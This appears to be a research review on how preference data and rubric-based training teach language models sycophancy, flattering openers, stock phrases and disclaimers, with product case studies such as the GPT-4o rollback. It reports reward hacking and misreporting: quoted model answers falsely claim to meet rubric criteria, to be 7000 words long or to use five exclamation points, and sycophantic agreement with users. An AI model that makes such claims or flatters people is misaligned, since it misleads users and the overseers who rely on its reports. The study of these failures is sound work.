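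This analysis counts agreement with correct and false beliefs together. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two. They used a language model to judge whether each user claim was valid and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's labels matched human labels on about 92% of test items. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

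| Dataset | Chose the more agreeable answer | Answers equally agreeable | Chose the less agreeable answer | Gap (points) | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

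Much of the raters' apparent preference for agreement in HH-RLHF was a preference for agreeing with people who were right. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models, the preference for agreement was strongest where agreement was least justified. A reward model trained on either dataset might still learn to favor agreement in general, because nothing forces it to account for whether the user is right.

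Shapira and colleagues conjectured that agreement spreads more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The Chatbot Arena result fits this, since Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own messages. The Community Alignment result fits less well. Annotators there also started their own conversations, as Movva and colleagues describe, but the gap is close to zero.

How the answers were generated may explain some of the difference. Community Alignment's developers asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and in 70% of pairs the two answers were equally agreeable. Answers on Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so voters have more chances to choose between an answer that agrees with them and one that corrects them.

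Preference datasets can't show that agreement itself caused these votes, but experiments from two studies come closer. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. For each prompt, crowdworkers chose between a correction with an explanation and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answers persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no belief of their own to defend.

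Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked how people rate a system that takes their side in a personal conflict. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where online commenters had judged the user wrong, then read an AI answer that either affirmed the user's actions or agreed with the commenters. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two AI systems over eight rounds. One system affirmed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other did so less often.

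Participants rated the affirming answers about 9% higher in quality in both experiments (0.64 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale). They also trusted the affirming system more and were more willing to use it again. The same answers left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. The effects held whether answers in the first experiment sounded human or machine-like, which makes it less likely that friendly wording explains the result.

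Participants in these experiments each saw one kind of answer rather than choosing between two, so those who read the affirming answer had no critical one to compare it with. A rater who sees both may notice what the affirming answer leaves out. Cheng and colleagues found, for instance, that the affirming system was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict. The experiments show that users reward a system for endorsing their actions, as in "You did what was right," but they don't show whether users reward openers like "Great question!"

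### Praise and warm tone

There is very little evidence on whether human raters prefer praise itself. In paired tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the flattering version about half the time, but the flattering versions mixed compliments with agreement.

The next-closest evidence is about tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 analysis by the organization behind Chatbot Arena, used a Gemini model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive answers beat them 59% of the time. One example of a very positive answer opens with "A very specific and delightful question!" and ends with "Happy fact-hunting!", so the category includes at least some flattering openers and closers.

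That example is also long and full of emojis and anecdotes about James Dean's dog, any of which might have won it the vote. LMArena tried to separate such features with a regression. When the regression included only tone and the number of emojis, the coefficient for very positive answers was 0.088 higher than the one for neutral answers. Adding length and formatting reduced the gap to 0.054, so those features accounted for more than a third of the apparent advantage of enthusiasm. The coefficient for emojis was close to zero in both versions.

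LMArena (now called Arena) acknowledges that the remaining difference could still reflect quality, because models that sound more positive may also give better answers. It had earlier hoped to run randomized trials on the effects of length and formatting. A similar trial that added an opener to half of a model's answers would show whether voters like the opener.

In Arena votes, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to prompts such as "Roast me". In Community Alignment, answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism won 12 points more often, according to Movva and colleagues. Reddit users preferred answers that took a critical stance, so a cheerful opener might annoy them even if it pleases Community Alignment raters.

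### Words that models overuse

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether people prefer the words that models overuse, such as "underscore" and "nuanced". One could apply their method to stock phrases, and their results show how hard it is to establish a small preference.

They first gave 9,853 abstracts of medical papers, cut in half, to two versions of a small Llama model, one from before preference training and one from after it. Each version wrote continuations, and they compared how often each word appeared in the two sets. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. The later version had also learned to follow instructions, so preference training is the likely cause of the increases but not the only possible one.

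Next, they had the later version write 500 short abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords and scored every abstract by how many of the overused words it contained. A word's score was its percentage increase divided by 1,000. They dropped abstracts with the most notorious AI words, such as "realm", and paired the highest-scoring abstracts with the lowest-scoring ones of similar length. The experiment used the 30 pairs with the largest differences in score.

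Participants preferred the abstract with more overused words in 52.4% of 4,039 choices. By a simple test, chance would produce a result this far from 50% in fewer than 1 in 100 experiments. But that test treats every choice as independent, although each participant made up to 20. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that accounts for differences between participants and between pairs. It again gives an estimate of 52.4%, which they report as highly significant, but their test compares the estimate with zero instead of 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which by the usual standard isn't enough to rule out chance.

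Participants chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the most overused word, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after the experiment, and suggest that the word may have stuck out to participants. People who were tired of "nuanced" by 2025 might have liked it earlier, when raters were judging Llama's answers. But the preferences measured in this experiment don't explain why the word became so overused.

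If the 52.4% is right, it corresponds to a bonus of about 0.1, which at β = 0.05 would multiply the odds of the wordier abstract by nearly 7. But that bonus is for a group of words, and the two abstracts in a pair also differed in other ways, so the bonus for any single word would probably be much smaller.

### Instructions, time and who is asked

Instructions can change which qualities raters reward. Hosking and colleagues asked one group to score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, as if they had sent the prompt themselves. Another group first checked the same answers for a list of errors, such as repetition and false statements, and then gave an overall score. The second group's scores were more closely related to the errors. This makes it plausible that Ouyang and colleagues taught InstructGPT to hedge by telling raters to reward humility, though nobody has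 compared raters with and without that instruction.

Without a checklist, raters gave little weight to some serious faults. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Raters can spot an unhelpful hedge, which resembles a refusal, without looking anything up, but they have to check a claim to find out that it is false.

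Raters may not have had long to judge the answers. Hosking and colleagues paid them £0.30 for each pair of answers scored for overall quality and £0.60 for each pair checked for errors. Median pay was just over £13 an hour, which implies about 80 seconds per pair for quality and under three minutes for errors. Some of the pairs were summaries of news articles, so raters had to read the article too.

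Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Many of their participants seem to have skimmed, since the researchers excluded 158 of 400 people for failing attention checks and another 18 for answering too fast. A hurried reader might also take claims such as "I have double-checked this" as a sign of quality. None of these studies varied how much time raters had, so the effect of time pressure is still a guess.

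Raters' backgrounds may also influence what they choose. AI companies often hire raters in Africa and Asia, while most published complaints about words like "delve" come from Europe and North America. Juzek and Ward therefore recruited 90% of their participants from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. This made the experiment more like real rating work, but without a comparison group from elsewhere, it can't show whether region matters. Age may matter too. Raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chat assistants existed, so raters may have preferred the vocabulary of their own generation.

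Groups of raters differ most clearly on refusals. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found there, and the refused requests were often toxic. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. A model trained on Chatbot Arena votes would learn to refuse less, while one trained on HH-RLHF would learn to deflect violent or illegal requests. The contrast can't be attributed to instructions alone, because the datasets also differ in their raters, their prompts and the models that wrote the answers. Still, a developer who mixes public datasets may be averaging opposite preferences.

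The effect of stakes also differs between datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that on Chatbot Arena the gap in favor of agreeable answers grew from 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 when a lot did. In HH-RLHF, it shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9. Crowdworkers playing a user may become more careful when a question looks serious, while people with a real problem may want support, but neither study tested this.

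Raters can only choose among the answers they see. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model and differed mainly in content, so its annotators' choices reveal less about which styles they prefer.

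A dataset can also create a misleading association. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability won 34 points less often, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. The examples suggest that these answers lost because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model might learn to penalize the topic everywhere. A reward model could also learn to penalize "consult a doctor" if the phrase appeared mostly in answers to questions unrelated to health.

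### Phrases without a direct test

For most stock phrases, studies of human raters have measured the effect of something similar rather than the phrase itself. The closest they come to disclaimers is refusals and deflections, but a disclaimer can accompany a full answer. Hosking and colleagues print a reply from Llama 2, instructed to be assertive, that gives a recipe for sloe gin and still recommends seeing a medical professional before drinking any alcohol. Their results on assertive wording therefore don't settle whether raters like disclaimers. The results are more suggestive about claims of success, since a claim to have checked an answer is assertive and might also discourage raters from looking for errors. None of these studies estimates the effect of a stock closing line.

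Paired tests with human raters would fill this gap, but they would have to be fairly large, because small preferences are enough to create a habit. A researcher would need about 1,200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 54 to 46 at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 comparisons, the preference would have to be about 64 to 36.

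## Training runs in which the phrases were counted

Measuring how far a rewarded phrase spreads requires training a model and counting the phrase during training. Several teams have done something like this since 2024, mostly with rubrics and AI judges. In one run, claims of success and similar remarks appeared in about three-quarters of the answers. The evidence about disclaimers is weaker, and no team counted flattering openers in these runs. The best evidence that reward can cause such habits comes from runs in which researchers deliberately added a reward for a particular feature.

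### Claims of success in three answers out of four

*OPD Before RL* compares fine-tuning and on-policy distillation as ways to prepare a small model, the student, for training with rubrics. In both, a larger teacher model sees the rubric but the student doesn't. In fine-tuning, the teacher writes complete answers and the student learns to imitate them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next token, and the student moves its probabilities toward the teacher's. After either method, the student goes through the same reinforcement learning, in which an AI judge, Qwen3-32B, marks each criterion as met or not met.

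The researchers searched the answers to science questions for mentions of the rubric and for remarks about the answer's own correctness, structure, length or numerical requirements. This wording became increasingly common in the run that began with fine-tuning. The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, telling it to quote supporting text and give no credit for bare claims.

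| Run, at step 600 | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

Unflagged answers kept their original scores, so the flagged answers in the first run lost an average of 0.57 points. Nearly all the loss came from the new instructions. Checking the quotations as well lowered the overall score only from 0.422 to 0.404.

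Regrading only the flagged answers favors the distilled model, because 98% of its answers were never graded under the stricter instructions. GPT-4o-mini graded every answer under similar instructions in a separate comparison on 500 new questions. The distilled models still scored higher, but by much less (0.735 to 0.682 for students with 3 billion parameters, and 0.829 to 0.815 for those with 7 billion). That comparison may use models from earlier in training, before the claims became so common.

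The two runs are good evidence that the preparation mattered, because the later training was the same. They are less direct evidence about the reward's effect. The wording spread while the judge was giving these answers high scores, and the regrading suggests that much of the credit was undeserved. But the researchers did not have the original judge rescore an answer with the claims deleted. A judge that checks only for the right topics might have given that answer full marks without them.

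The reward can no longer correct the habit once most answers score full marks. At step 600 of the fine-tuned run, all eight sampled answers received full credit on 41.2% of prompts. This kind of training compares answers to the same prompt, so on those prompts the rubric score could not favor an answer that gave a real derivation over one that only claimed to.

### A perfect score for a missing derivation

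One of the science questions asks for the partition function, Z, and a derivation of the Boltzmann distribution for particles that must stay a minimum distance apart. The distribution gives the probability of each arrangement of the particles from its energy, and Z is the sum that makes those probabilities add up to 1. A good answer must write out this sum over only the allowed arrangements and derive the distribution from it.

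As quoted in *OPD Before RL*, the fine-tuned model's answer outlines a combinatorial count, then Z, then the final distribution, but doesn't write any of them out. It includes claims that it is factual, clearly labeled and "at least 7000 words long", and ends with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it 1.000, the highest possible score.

The claim about length is almost certainly false. The judge could read at most 8,192 tokens at once, and 7,000 English words usually take more than that, even without the question and rubric. Several of the answer's other sentences read like grading criteria turned into statements.

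The distilled model wrote out the sum for Z, stated the restriction on spacing and gave a formula for the probability of each arrangement. This answer scored 0.648. If one model had produced both answers during training, this judge's scores would have trained it toward the empty answer.

### How the teacher may have seeded the wording

Reinforcement learning amplifies wording that the policy already produces, so the claims must have had an earlier source, which the researchers suspect was the teacher's answers. The teacher's instructions listed the criteria with their weights and told it to maximize the total score but not to mention the rubric, points or scoring. A teacher could follow these instructions and still write "This answer covers every required step", and the statement might be true.

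A student that imitates such answers learns both the content and the claim. If the judge then treats the claim as evidence of the content, reinforcement learning can favor the claim even when the content is missing. The penalty for moving away from the reference model also had a coefficient of only 0.001, so it did little to discourage a rewarded phrase. The distilled student learned from the teacher's probabilities too, but never had to reproduce a complete teacher-written answer.

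This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not report how often the teacher's answers contained such claims. Repeating the training with the claims removed from those answers would test the explanation directly.

In a second fine-tuned run, the researchers asked the teacher for a complete answer based on the rubric, without telling it to maximize the score. During reinforcement learning, the student began writing outlines instead of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance but did neither, and the judge gave it all 30 points.

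By step 896, a search for lists of instructions such as "Discuss" and "Provide" flagged 42.6% of this model's answers. The teacher's instructions may therefore affect which kind of empty wording spreads, although with only one run for each set of instructions, the difference could be due to chance. Changing the instructions didn't stop the judge from rewarding answers with missing content. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

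### "This meets the criteria" and "I checked this"

The claims quoted in *OPD Before RL* mostly describe the answer as complete, well organized or compliant with the rubric. They don't include statements that the model checked anything. The 75.2% figure also includes mentions of the rubric, so it doesn't measure how often a model writes "I have double-checked this".

He, Li and colleagues (2025) report examples in *AdvancedIF* where the model came closer to claiming that it had checked its answer. They trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, with a reward of 1 if an AI judge found that the answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the model began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!"

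In response, the researchers trained the judge on human experts' verdicts for individual criteria, which raised its agreement with experts from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a response free of artifacts such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other requires a complete last sentence. Because the reward was all or nothing, an answer could lose all of it for one self-evaluation, as under Rubicon's defense rubric. Kimi K2's ban on self-justification targets similar wording.

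He and colleagues report that the added criteria fully addressed the problem, but they support this with sample answers rather than counts. In one sample, a kindergarten teacher asks for up to five jokes about numbers, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. The model trained without the extra criteria explains after each joke how it meets the request. It then writes, "I've made sure that all the jokes explicitly mention numbers between 1-10", and adds that about half discuss fruit and vegetables, though four of the five do. It then revises one joke and prints the whole set again.

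The model trained with the extra criteria gives five jokes and no commentary. The criteria removed the false claim but not the mistake behind it. All five jokes involve fruit or vegetables, so this answer is further from the request than the other one.

Another sample comes from a run that used the original judge, before its extra training. The user asks for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation points. The model writes a draft with 14, reports a "Total of 5 exclamation points used", and then rewrites the invitation several times. Unlike "all instructions are followed", the reported total describes a specific check, and a reader can count the exclamation points and see that it is wrong.

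The comparison with and without the extra criteria suggests that penalizing self-evaluation during training suppresses it, but doesn't show how much reward self-evaluation had earned before. He and colleagues also don't report how often the model wrote such lines before reinforcement learning, so their evidence that the reward caused the habit is weaker than a count over time would be.

### Disclaimers in medical rubrics

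A judge that gives credit for a bare claim of success has usually made a mistake, but it can correctly give credit for a disclaimer because many medical rubrics include a criterion for one. A typical criterion is that the response advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies training on such rubrics. The researchers used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts by what each one rewards. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria for avoiding something, such as a false statement, made up 8.6%. They then compared how often Qwen2.5-7B met each kind of criterion before and after training with a strong AI judge.

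| Type of criterion | Share of total weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Facts and topics to include | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Other things to leave out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The disclaimer score improved by about 35 points, more than the score for any other category. That improvement accounts for roughly a fifth of the total gain in rubric score, though disclaimers have less than a tenth of the weight.

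Training raised the rubric scores but did not make the answers better overall. A panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, compared the model's answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. It rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The additional disclaimers apparently did not make the answers seem safer. The average safety rating fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61 out of 7, although the instructions for the top rating call for appropriate caveats.

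The researchers interpret their correlational data as suggesting that a model can meet disclaimer criteria by adding boilerplate. They counted how many criteria the answers met, not how often any phrase appeared. A boilerplate "consult a doctor" might meet the same criterion as specific advice such as "See a doctor today if the rash spreads to your eyes."

The answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. When answers to the same prompt became longer during training, they tended to meet more disclaimer criteria, with a correlation of 0.42. Disclaimers may therefore have become more common partly because the model included more of everything. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that training increased the share of disclaimer criteria met, although the researchers ran each setup only once. Testing whether the reward for disclaimers caused the increase would require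 another run without those criteria. The researchers propose changing the weights of different criteria as future work.

People may be partly responsible for the preference. Language models generated the training rubrics, which came from a collection called RubricHub. But when the researchers repeated the analysis on HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose rubrics physicians wrote, disclaimers had an even larger share of the weight, 18.6%. The share of these criteria that the trained model met also rose, from 45.4% to 56.2%, although it had not trained on HealthBench. The physicians may have had good reasons to want each disclaimer in a specific conversation, but a model trained on many such rubrics could still learn to add a generic one everywhere.

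### Adding a preference on purpose

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment, CHERRL, that gives a known bonus for a chosen feature. One copy of an AI judge scores the answer against its rubric, and a second looks only for the feature. The training reward is

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b,

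where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. Since the rubric score alone runs up to 1, the bonus is worth half of a perfect answer.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in eight runs, testing four types of preference on both medical questions and instruction-following tasks. They counted a habit as established when the average bonus was large enough and the feature was common enough among the highest-scoring answers. They also measured whether the feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any habit had formed. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means good answers contained the feature more often than other answers.

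| Rewarded feature | Kind of feature | Task | Early odds ratio | Step when the habit took hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or reassuring closing | Stock phrase (closer) | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| "Feel free" closing | Stock phrase (closer) | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Words such as "empower" | Favored vocabulary | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Three-part structure | Formatting | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
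| Praise of the answer itself | Stock phrase (claim of success) | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Praise of the answer itself | Stock phrase (claim of success) | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Polite or reassuring closing | Stock phrase (closer) | Instructions | – | Did not take hold |
| Fixed structure | Formatting | Medical | – | Did not take hold |

This is causal evidence, because the researchers controlled the bonus and also trained models without it. Rewarding a closing phrase or self-praise can make a model use it habitually. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary judges give such a reward, and few are likely to give one this large. "Feel free" closings spread faster with larger bonuses, reaching 20% of high-scoring answers at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, step 93 with 0.5, and step 80 with 1.0.

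With the same bonus for polite closings, the model learned to add them habitually within 68 steps on medical questions but not on instruction-following tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that polite closings were too rare in the latter for training to reinforce them. The model was able to produce the rewarded tone, since it did so in 98.7% of attempts when asked.

Within each type of task, habits that appeared more often in good answers took hold sooner. This pattern is only suggestive, because there were just three habits per task. It fits the idea that a phrase gets an early boost when good answers happen to contain it. Self-praise was initially more common in bad answers, which may explain why it took so long to spread.

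Self-praise also lowered scores the most. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. It scored 43.2 with a bonus for polite closings and only 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. On a test of instruction following, the self-praise run scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for training without a bonus. The researchers don't explain why self-praise lowered scores more than polite closings did. In *OPD Before RL*, claims about the answer replaced content, whereas a short "feel free to ask" can be added without replacing any.

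The experiment also shows why developers might miss such habits. One automated monitor sampled answers from 16 points in each run and examined each point separately. It flagged none of the three medical runs where a habit formed, even when it had access to the scores. A different system, which compared early answers with late ones, detected all six habits.

### From a few comparisons to a formatting habit

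A reward model can learn a similar preference from the comparisons it is trained on. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced this process from the data to the finished policy in *From Lists to Emojis*. They added two features, bold text and lists, which are formatting rather than stock phrases.

The researchers began with public comparisons of answers and removed every pair that contained the feature. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the feature and the rejected answer was the same text without it. After training a reward model on the mixture, they tested it on 200 pairs that differed only in that feature.

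| Share of added pairs | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The 0.70% row represents at most about 500 pairs. The researchers changed only the added data, which shows that these pairs caused the stronger preferences.

Policies trained with these reward models through direct preference optimization used more bold text and lists, even when the reward model had seen none of the added pairs. Adding pairs with bold text increased the use of bold further. Both kinds of formatting increased more when the policy kept generating new answers for the reward model to score than when it trained once on a fixed set. The first round of repeated training, on 20,000 prompts, produced about as much of the formatting as a single pass over all 60,000.

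Zhang and colleagues examined affirmative tone, the closest feature to a stock phrase in their study, but did not add pairs with any stock phrase. They found that both people and GPT-4 leaned toward an affirmative tone in existing preference data. In paired tests, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the affirmative version 89% of the time, while four of the six other models usually preferred the other version.

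A reward model could probably learn to favor "I hope this helps" in the same way, since the phrase is about as easy to recognize as bold text. But the two answers in each added pair were identical apart from the feature, and a reward model would probably learn much less about the phrase from the same number of ordinary pairs.

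## What happened in released products

In April 2025, ChatGPT became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew an update within days. Tests run that spring found explicit medical disclaimers in about a quarter of answers from the oldest model tested and in almost none from the newest. OpenAI has named a reward as a likely cause of the flattery and of its models' later tendency to mention goblins. Most other product changes have no published explanation beyond a remark that users asked for them.

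### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25. In its release notes, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Users soon noticed that it agreed with them about all sorts of things. To limit the damage, the company edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, late on April 27. It began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

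OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on its training. It first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, which cover things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some outsiders suspected the system prompt instead, and MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* mentions a recent change to it as a possible cause.

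Changing the weights of two reward signals could make flattery more common even if neither signal changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal lowers a flattering answer's reward by 0.3 and the thumbs signal raises it by 0.5. If training gives them weights of 80% and 20%, flattery lowers the overall reward by 0.14. With equal weights, flattery raises it by 0.10. At β = 0.1, flattery that starts in 5% of answers would fall to 1.3% in the first case and rise to 12.5% in the second.

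OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It didn't describe a training run that left out only the thumbs signal, which would have tested the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, much of the preference came from people, as one might expect given the experiments where users gave higher ratings to systems that took their side. A thumbs-up applies to a whole answer, so you can't tell from it whether the user liked a compliment, the agreement or the information.

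Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Experienced staff also chatted with the model, and some thought it "felt" slightly off. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new model with those of people using the existing version. The users given the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided that their reaction outweighed the staff's doubts.

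The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, it earns more reward in training and then improves the trial results. The testers' impressions did not depend on those ratings. After the rollback, the company said it would add tests for sycophancy and let such impressions block a launch even when the metrics are good.

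Neither account includes a count of flattering openers, so we can't tell from them whether such openers became more or less common. OpenAI lists problems that go well beyond praise, including validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. The episode is therefore better evidence about agreement and emotional validation than about openers like "Great question!"

### "Good question" by design

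Four months later, OpenAI deliberately added compliments to its new model, GPT-5, after users complained that it was too formal. In a post quoted in the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, the company promised "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question" or "Great start". It said these were not flattery and that it had found no rise in sycophancy in internal tests compared with the previous personality.

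Both results could be true, because a test of whether a model endorses false claims or bad ideas could miss a compliment at the start of an otherwise frank answer. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user complained that "Great question!" was "leaking into responses" where it hadn't appeared before. This is only one complaint, and the user had just read the announcement and may have been watching for the phrase.

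OpenAI kept adjusting the tone of its everyday chat models. The changes below come from the August post, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) and the company's release notes.

| Date | Model | Announced change | Method named |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer, with touches like "Good question" | None |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Warmer and more conversational | New model |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, adapts tone to context | System prompt |
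| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded | None |
| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and preambles | New model |
| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "If you want…" | None |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, fewer overly long answers | None |

The number of compliments in ChatGPT's responses may have risen and fallen over these months for reasons that had little to do with what raters preferred in any one training run. Users still influenced the result, but partly by complaining to the company. The company can respond to a complaint with a new reward, a new line in the system prompt or both, and only the January entry makes clear which it used.

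### What a ban in the system prompt implies

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, which have long included rules about openers. In July 2024, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*, they instructed Claude not to begin with "Certainly" and to avoid filler such as "Of course!" and "Great!" The May 2025 prompt for the Claude 4 models went further, instructing Claude never to start by describing a question, idea or observation with a positive adjective such as "good," "great" or "fascinating."

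Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares such rules to warning signs, which usually exist because somebody once did what they forbid. On this reading, Claude had been praising people's questions before Anthropic told it to stop. That is plausible, but the rule appeared about a month after the GPT-4o update, so Anthropic might also have added it as a precaution after a competitor's embarrassment.

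The history behind the ban on goblins is known. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it traced its models' creature metaphors to a reward for a playful personality. Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in the coding tool Codex noticed the goblins at once, so OpenAI added an instruction against them. This suppressed the habit, but the model still had it from training. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for anyone who wanted the creatures back.

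If Claude's rule against praise had a similar origin, Anthropic's training either increased the habit or failed to remove it, but we can't tell which from the rule alone. Adding a line to the prompt is also much quicker than another round of training, so Anthropic may have added the rule even if training could have fixed the problem.

A fairly simple experiment could measure how often the trained model praises questions when nobody tells it not to. Anthropic explains in *System prompts* that updates to its apps' prompts don't apply to the Claude API, which programmers use to access the models directly. A researcher could send the same questions through the API with and without the rule against such praise and count the compliments. The counts wouldn't show what taught the model to praise questions.

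A rule's disappearance is just as hard to interpret. Willison (2026) compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. According to an automated summary of the differences, the 5.1 prompt no longer includes rules against thanking users for reaching out, inviting them to keep talking or repeating that Claude is willing to talk. These courtesies resemble stock closers. Anthropic might have trained the habit away, decided it was harmless or moved the rules to text it doesn't publish. It publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

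Prompts can create stock wording as well as remove it. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes a sample answer to a parent who wants a blue hedgehog on a birthday banner, in which Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent Claude the same request, it offered the same axolotl in almost the same words. A distinctive phrase in a product can therefore come straight from the prompt, though the axolotl might not turn up in other answers, since a request that matches the example exactly is the easiest case for copying.

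### The decline in medical disclaimers

Medical disclaimers seem to have nearly disappeared from several companies' models. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) collected 500 health questions based on common internet searches, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025, they put every question to each model three times.

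An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly described the model's limitations, as in "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Advice to consult a doctor did not count.

| Year of model | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.5% |
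| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 | 0.97% |

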